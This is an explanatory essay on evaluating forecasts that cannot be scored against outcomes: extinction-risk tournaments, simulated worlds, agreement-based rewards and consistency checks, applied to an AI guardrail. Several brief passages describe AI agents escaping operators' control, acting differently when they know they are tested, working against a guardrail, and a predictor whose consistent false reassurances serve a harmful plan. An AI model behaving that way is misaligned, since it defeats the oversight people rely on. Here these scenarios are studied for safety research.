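By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare people's short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between the two for every long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

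Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Those benchmarks are some evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But they aren't four independent tests, because faster progress than expected would raise all of them together. They also don't test predictions about what would happen after AI became capable, since someone could have expected the gold medal and still thought extinction very unlikely.

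A correlation with long-term risk would also have been hard to interpret. Typical participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions favor people who expect the world to carry on as before, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will prevent that.

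The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Those answers will show whether forecasters who were accurate over eight years tend to hold a particular view of the risk. That would be better evidence than accuracy over three years, although the answers still won't include an extinction.

### Looking for a question that would settle the argument

In an eight-week follow-up study in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

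The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% during the study, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points.

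A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later. If a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and a dangerous finding a 5% chance, the finding can raise the forecast to at most 0.12% / 5%, or 2.4%. It would reach 2.4% only if every path to catastrophe went through the finding.

This limit is easy to overlook. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagines a sceptic who gives extinction from AI a chance of one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching that estimate implies an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000 today. To be consistent with the original estimate, the sceptic could go no higher than one in 10,000 after the attack.

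The institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to resolve most of the disagreement, people would already disagree less. The two groups also tended to want different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the intended goals, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power. Neither group gave much weight to near-term economic effects.

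The groups disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in most economically important fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, so a question that resolves in 2030 can provide only a little evidence about which group is right.

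Several questions together might work better than one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose groups of early-warning signs that are closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another. Suppose five signs all appear, and each is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds of extinction by 32, and a forecast of 0.38% becomes about 11%. If all five reflect the same event, they count as only one sign, and the forecast rises to 0.76%.

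The "twice as likely" figure is the hardest part to check. Researchers can count how often a sign appears and see whether people predicted it, but they have no sample of worlds that went extinct. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting precursors helps only if they really are precursors.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for putting a probability on extinction from AI. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases, a reliable model or personal judgement, and they find neither suitable cases nor a good model for this question. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animals and to the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither comparison shows whether people could build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This leaves only personal judgement, which needs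 a track record.

One argument is that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In a hypothetical example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, and about a trillion with the Brier score itself.

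Checking the second forecaster's calibration at 1% would be much quicker. Only about half a percent of the events given a 1% chance would happen, and 3,000 such forecasts would probably be enough to show the difference. Getting those 3,000 would take about 300,000 forecasts in all, because only one event in a hundred has a true chance below 1%. So exaggeration of ordinary small risks can be detected. But someone would still have to argue that a person who exaggerates the risk of rare accidents also exaggerates the risk of extinction.

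Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so a number at the high end of one's range seems safer. This reasoning applies to rare events only if someone survives to score the forecast. For extinction, the incentive is to give a low number, because forecasts can be scored only if extinction hasn't happened, and higher estimates then get larger penalties.

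Their argument about democracy doesn't depend on this arithmetic. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept. A number that a forecaster can't explain isn't such a reason, even if it's right.

Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that people who call the risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, just a vaguer one. Probabilities show how views change as news comes in. In December 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance to a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Following the forecasts would have been useful, but people could tell that they had moved in the right direction only after the invasion resolved the question. A rising forecast of extinction may be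 a response to good evidence or to fashion, and nobody will be able to learn which from a later event.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that uncertainty also undermines their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how they know restrictions would increase it.

Some decisions may also not need an accurate estimate. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would cost about $3,300 per expected life saved using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and about $400 using the experts' 3%. Either would be a bargain, so a government wouldn't need to know which group was right. If the risk were one in a million, the cost would be $12.5 million per life, which many governments would refuse to pay.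 The one-tenth reduction also needs support, because it is an estimate of what would happen if somebody carried out the measure.

The two sides agree that forecasts of nearer events are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor would use forecasts of AI's economic effects and its performance on realistic tasks. Hickman thinks policymakers gain more from identifying what might lead to a catastrophe than from knowing the exact probability of extinction.

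### Scoring the steps before a catastrophe

A guardrail can use forecasts about such steps without knowing exactly how likely extinction is to follow. If an AI agent could wipe out humanity only by first escaping its operators' control, the chance that an action leads to extinction can't be greater than the chance that it leads to an escape. Scientist AI could estimate the chance of an escape, and researchers could score its forecasts against attempted escapes in closed test environments.

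No record could still ever contain a "yes" answer to the extinction question. Questions about escape overlap with it only partly, because people could observe either answer. But agents may behave differently when they know that the environment is closed, so the tests may not be typical of real use.

The limit this puts on the chance of extinction is also only as low as people can confirm. As with audits for rare errors, confirming that no more than one action in 10,000 leads to an escape would take about 30,000 escape-free trials. Even then, the limits for 10,000 such actions would add up to 100%, so they would not limit the total risk. For an agent that takes millions of actions, a useful limit would require a far lower chance of escape per action, and confirming it would take far more trials.

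There may also be paths to extinction that don't involve an agent escaping. For example, an agent could help someone make a deadly pathogen while remaining under its operators' control. Researchers could add a question about that and test it with harmless microbes, but no number of scored forecasts would show that they had thought of every path.

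## Simulations, agreement and consistency as substitutes for an outcome

When a forecast's outcome will never be observed, researchers have instead compared the forecast with events in a simulated world, other people's forecasts, or the same forecaster's answers to related questions. The value of such a comparison depends on how closely the substitute matches the truth.

### Worlds that researchers can run again

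After an intelligence failure, analysts ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to find better ways of answering such questions. Nobody can re-run history, so FOCUS had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. IARPA credits the programme with helping analysts to answer counterfactual questions correctly. The evidence for this must come from the simulations, because only there could the organisers find out what a different action led to.

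*ForecastBench-Sim*, published in June 2026, tests AI models in a similar way. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players play 60 turns, and the researchers save the game. A program turns the saved state into a report with maps and about 300 lines of text, and the forecaster sees only this report. In one world, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities at turn 60, and the forecaster must estimate the probability that it will have more than 25 at turn 240. The researchers then continue the saved game to turn 240, a step called a rollout, and count Komi's cities.

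To resolve a question about an intervention, the researchers make a copy, or fork, of the saved game, change one thing in it and continue from there. In one experiment they give a civilisation 500 extra gold, and in another they switch the government to a republic. A question of the form *P*(*Y*|do(*X*)) then resolves like any other.

The average Brier score of nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.205 for turn 90, peaked at 0.287 for turn 210, and was 0.264 for turn 270. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the models did worse than that on average at turns 210 and 270. They made almost no mistakes on questions about the report itself, which suggests that they had trouble with forecasting rather than reading.

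To test whether the models understood the interventions, the researchers scored two forecasts against the outcome in the fork, one made without information about the change and one made with it. The information improved the scores of all nine models, with an average gain of between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

Such a gain doesn't prove that a model predicted the effect correctly. Suppose a treasury passes some threshold in 60% of games, with or without the extra gold. A model that raises its forecast from 40% to 50% when it is given information about the gold improves its expected Brier score from 0.28 to 0.25, although the gold makes no difference. A stricter test would compare the change in the forecast with the change in the outcome between the two branches.

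*ForecastBench-Sim* also reports a placebo control on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which added an "if" clause that changed nothing. The Brier score barely changed with the placebo, from 0.169 to 0.165, but rose to 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. The paper takes this as a sign that the model responded to the content of the intervention and not just to the conditional wording. But the higher score means the forecasts became much less accurate, so the control is not evidence that the model predicted the effect well. The paper presents these runs as demonstrations and not as a full test.

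A fork can also answer a counterfactual question if everything except the change stays the same, including the random numbers. The difference between the two branches is then the effect of the gold in that particular game. If the fork uses new random numbers, it shows only one of the things that could have followed. Reusing the numbers may not be enough, because one extra battle can use up a number, so that every later event draws a different one.

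*ForecastBench-Sim* also proposes continuing the same saved game many times and counting how often an event happens. Researchers could then compare a forecast of 70% with a frequency of, say, 62%, rather than with the single yes-or-no outcome of a real-world event.

### A weakness found in the game

Simulations make it easy to gather examples of disasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* collects ranges as well as yes-or-no probabilities, and each range includes a 10th percentile, a value that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. For treasuries at the two longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the 10th percentile.

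Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) looked at such ranges more closely in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower is better for both scores, but the forecaster who does best on one can differ from the forecaster who does best on the other.

Suppose a treasury ends up with 100 gold. Ann had forecast a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 1,000, and Ben an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 10,000. Ben has the better Brier score on whether the treasury will exceed 300, 0.04 against Ann's 0.09. But he does much worse on the continuous score, 396 against 81, because 10,000 is much further from the actual amount than Ann's 1,000.

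Merrill and colleagues found the same disagreement among AI models. They calculated the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy, which would be +1 if the more capable model were always more accurate. It was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the game, but −0.42 on ranges at the longest horizon. The more capable models detected growth and extrapolated it too far, which raised the top of their ranges but not the bottom.

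The pattern also appeared in real data where growth accelerated and then stopped or reversed. The correlation was negative for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, American house prices before the crash, and prices during hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because they knew the growth had ended. But they also tested every usable season of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, and there the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at twenty weeks. The correlation did not reverse in this way for influenza. In artificial series with steady growth followed by a crash, the more capable models did better.

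Knowing about the danger didn't always help models forecast. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

The game helped researchers find a weakness quickly, and real outcomes confirmed that the weakness also existed outside it. This kind of confirmation isn't possible for actions that a guardrail blocks, because those actions have no real outcomes.

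### The same form with different content

"What happens if this civilisation becomes a republic?" and "What happens if the system releases this answer?" have the same form. Describing questions only by form and horizon makes the game's record seem to cover the guardrail's questions, but the overlap disappears when the description also includes the subject. Relying on the broader description means assuming that a model able to predict what gold does to a civilisation can also predict what an answer does to a would-be poisoner.

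Events in the game can be very unlike those in the real world. In 91% of the simulated worlds, a treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak by the forecast date. A model that learned to expect this would forecast most real governments' budgets badly. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, and *ForecastBench-Sim* warns that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. An AI agent trying to get past a guardrail could be such an opponent.

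In Freeciv, forecasts about a civilisation's extinction can still be scored after it happens. In the world with Komi, two of the five civilisations have lost all their territory by turn 60. Questions about the fall of a civilisation can resolve either way, so forecasters gain nothing by always giving a low probability. But how often civilisations fall depends on the game's rules, so a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on these questions may know nothing about the chance that humanity dies out.

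Researchers can measure how far skill carries over from the game to real-world questions when they have records of both. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores in the game and on ForecastBench's real-world questions was 0.43. It was 0.63 at the game's shortest horizon and 0.17 at turn 210. The ranking of models therefore carries over to some extent, but a model could rank first in both settings and be overconfident in only one.

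### Paying forecasters to agree

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. Karger and colleagues proposed it for questions such as the effect of a mask mandate. They recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organisers can pay immediately, which matters for questions about 2100 or about a catastrophe that would make a later prize worthless.

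Rewarding people for predicting careful forecasters is meant to make them careful too, since that should be the best way to predict the others. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. All three saying 500 million is an equilibrium in game theory, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own forecast. But all three saying 0 is also an equilibrium, because anyone who works harder and gives a different number loses the prize.

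To rule out the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone expects people who work seriously to reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

A more general model gives each forecaster a private estimate that is correct on average and becomes more precise with effort. The forecaster's payoff is

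−*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *m*)² − cost of effort,

where *f* is the forecast, *θ* is the truth and *m* is the average forecast of the whole group. The weight *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and *π* is the size of the prize for agreement. The private estimate is the forecaster's best guess at both *θ* and *m*, so it pays to report it, and a larger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

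This argument depends on the private estimates being correct on average. If everybody's estimate were 20 points too high and nobody knew, the reported forecasts would be 20 points too high as well. They would be as close together as before, and the organisers would pay the same prizes.

Rewards for agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if all 50 search in the same places, they find it or miss it together, and the chance that they miss it is 90%.

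### The two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. They randomly divided the forecasters into three groups. One could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win them only by luck.

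On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, −0.34 for the control group and −0.87 for superforecasters. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel (−0.61 compared with −0.51).

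Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters were competing to be accurate, so participants had reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth. Two teams that only predict each other have no such reason to expect accuracy, and nobody can give them one on a question that never resolves.

In the second experiment, the teams did predict each other. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the 2020 total if the government introduced them immediately. After two weeks, the teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. The pooled forecasts favoured combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with a predicted reduction of more than 40,000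 deaths in 2020.

No one can score the policy estimates, but the forecasts of total deaths resolved. The pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in 2021 by 29 September. The teams agreed closely about the policies but expected a much smaller epidemic than the one that occurred. A policy probably prevents more deaths in a larger epidemic, so their estimates of lives saved may also have been too low, even if they ranked the policies correctly.

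Later research partly supports the teams' ranking. One study also found that banning large gatherings had little effect, but several others found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the ranking implied. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honesty without a known answer and calls the evidence for them "limited and generally weak". In one experiment with a related method, players soon settled on untruthful answers that paid better, and players who received a fixed fee were more honest. The game was easy to exploit because it was very simple and had many rounds. Being honest also took no effort, so the players needed a reward less than people researching a difficult forecast would.

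### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own last forecast as the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and may change the market's probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Someone who moved it from *q*₀ to *q*₁ then receives

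*r* log(*q*₁ / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)),

where *r* is the last forecast. If one unit is worth $100, moving the market from 50% to 70% earns about $17 when the last forecast is 80%, and loses about $9 when it is 50%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.

People who repeat the current forecast earn nothing from this formula, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The equilibrium that takes the least effort, in which everyone gives the same number, is therefore much less attractive than it was for Anna, Bob and Charlie.

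The last forecaster's report substitutes for the true answer because that person has seen every earlier report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster can't gain by misleading later forecasters if enough others report between that forecaster and the last one, since their information outweighs a single false report. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and reasons perfectly. It also assumes that their pieces of information are independent once the true answer is fixed, so that one person's misleading evidence doesn't make another's more likely. Srinivasan and colleagues name experiments as the most important next step.

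### Forecasters that share their mistakes

AI models could fill such teams and markets cheaply, but it is hard to defend the assumption that they are independent, because different models learn from much of the same text and copies of one model are nearly identical.

Suppose a market starts at 50% and five forecasters each find evidence for yes, of a kind that is right 70% of the time. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the market should rise to 70%, 84%, 93%, 97% and finally 98.6%. If the forecasters are copies of one model that have all found the same article, there is only one piece of evidence, and the market should rise to 70% and stay there. Copies that treat one another as independent will still push it to 98.6%, and the market will pay them for doing so, even though the true answer would be no in about 30 of 100 such cases.

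Shared mistakes can also make two teams agree more closely. For example, two teams might each have ten forecasters whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Correlation between any two forecasters' errors | Typical distance of a team's average from the truth | Typical distance between the two teams' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.6 | 8 points | 2.8 points |

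Someone who judged the teams by how well they agreed would trust the less accurate pair more.

AI models built by different companies can make the same mistake. Merrill and colleagues collected forecasts from 29 models across seven providers, and the more capable models tended to extend growth too far. A panel of the best models could have agreed on a range whose top was much too high, and comparing their forecasts with one another would not have revealed the error.

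The equilibrium argument also weakens when the forecasters are copies. A copy can predict what another will say by answering quickly itself, so a quick answer is as likely to match as a careful one. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership secret to prevent cheating, but copies can coordinate without communicating. Karger and colleagues tested their method on people, and Srinivasan and colleagues only proved theorems, so neither result shows how well agreement works among AI forecasters.

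Organisers can measure how correlated the models' errors are on questions that have resolved, and then choose models that make different mistakes. This helps with unresolved questions only if the models' errors are similarly correlated on those questions. A model that makes different mistakes from the others on election forecasts may make all the same mistakes about AI agents.

LawZero could learn more from disagreement between its Predictors than from agreement. If it trained several Predictors separately on the same data and with the same prior, they would all be approximating the same posterior. If one answered 2% and another 10% to the same question, at least one of them would differ from the posterior by 4 percentage points or more. If both answered 2%, they could be right about the posterior or have made the same mistake.

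### Catching contradictions

A forecaster's answers can also be checked against each other, as the puzzles on coherence showed. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated this check for questions about real events. They ask a model for the probabilities of several related statements, each in a separate query, and test whether the answers obey ten rules of probability.

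The simplest rule is that a statement and its negation must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives 60% to "the Democrats will win" and 60% to "the Democrats will not win", a trader can sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. For probabilities *a* and *b* given to a statement and its negation, in a market that adjusts its prices as people trade, the guaranteed profit is

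−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The measure is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. For 50% and 60%, it is 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. For 89% and 1%, the total is also 10 points away from 100%, but the measure is 0.057 because it is stricter near 0% and 100%. That is useful for a guardrail, which deals mostly with small risks.

Another rule is that today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts expected later. The sceptic in Hickman's example broke this rule. A consistency check can therefore expose a mistake in a forecast about extinction, even though nobody would be left to score the forecast if extinction happened.

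Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions that resolved in mid-2024. For some consistency rules, such as those about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and the Brier score was above 0.9. For others, the correlation was weak.

These correlations compare different forecasters, and general ability may improve both consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues in effect tested whether making a model's answers more consistent also makes them more accurate. They built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The answers became more consistent on the rules the program targeted, but not on other rules, and the forecasts didn't become more accurate.

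In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions with known answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the real outcomes of these questions and 2,000 more from a forecasting platform, which improved its forecasts of later events. They tested its long-term forecasts with the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, on questions that resolve as late as 2028.

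The size of the improvement is uncertain. Chandak and colleagues report in their main text that contradictions fell by 44% on the trading measure and 19% on a statistical measure. But their detailed results give 15% and 4%, and the ten individual checks average to these smaller figures.

Consistency between a statement and its negation even got worse, as the trading measure rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A forecaster who gives 50% to a statement and 70% to its negation scores about 0.043, and raising the 70% to 74% brings the score to about 0.063. So a model can become better at forecasting and still contradict itself more on the simplest rule. We won't know how accurate its forecasts for 2028 are until those questions resolve.

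### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent by taking every answer from the same simulation. Suppose it simulates a river 1,000 times. A large flood occurs in 20 runs, and the dam fails in five of those and in no others. The forecaster therefore gives a probability of 2% to a flood, 25% to a dam failure given a flood, and 0.5% to both. These answers are consistent, since 2% of 25% is 0.5%, and they also follow every other rule of probability, because each is a share of the same runs.

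If the simulation has too little rain, the true chances could be 10% for the flood and 60% for a failure given a flood. The chance of both would then be 6%, 12 times the forecast. Someone could use the same method to answer questions about real countries, by counting the games of Freeciv in which an event happens, and the answers would pass every consistency check.

A contradiction between forecasts gives a minimum for the error. If a forecaster gives 60% to a statement and 60% to its negation, at least one answer must be 10 or more points too high. Even perfect consistency doesn't limit how large the error can be.

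This limits what the checks can do for LawZero. Its safety argument is mainly about a Predictor whose false reassurances are consistent enough with each other to serve a harmful plan. Consistency checks are good at finding scattered mistakes, but they detect less as false answers become more consistent with each other.

### Choosing a substitute

The most useful substitute depends on why the outcome is missing.

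| Kind of question | Substitute that helps most | What people still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Agreement and consistency, until the answer arrives | That the forecasters don't share a mistake about the distant future |
| Expensive | Agreement, with a random audit to measure its errors | That the panel's errors are small enough for the audit to correct |
| Interventional | A forked simulation | That people and AI agents behave as they do in the simulation |
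| Counterfactual | A fork with the same random numbers, or a saved copy of the real system | That the copy includes everything that affected the outcome |
| Extinction | Consistency, to find contradictory estimates | That the estimates are right as well as consistent |

An estimate can pass the tests of consistency, agreement and simulation and still be wrong. In the toxin example, the 30% risk of releasing the answer could be the product of three chances, including a 60% chance that the user tries the steps, so the numbers are consistent. Several Predictors trained on the same data might agree on them, and simulated users might try the steps 60% of the time. But if only 10% of real users would try them, the true risk would be about 5%.
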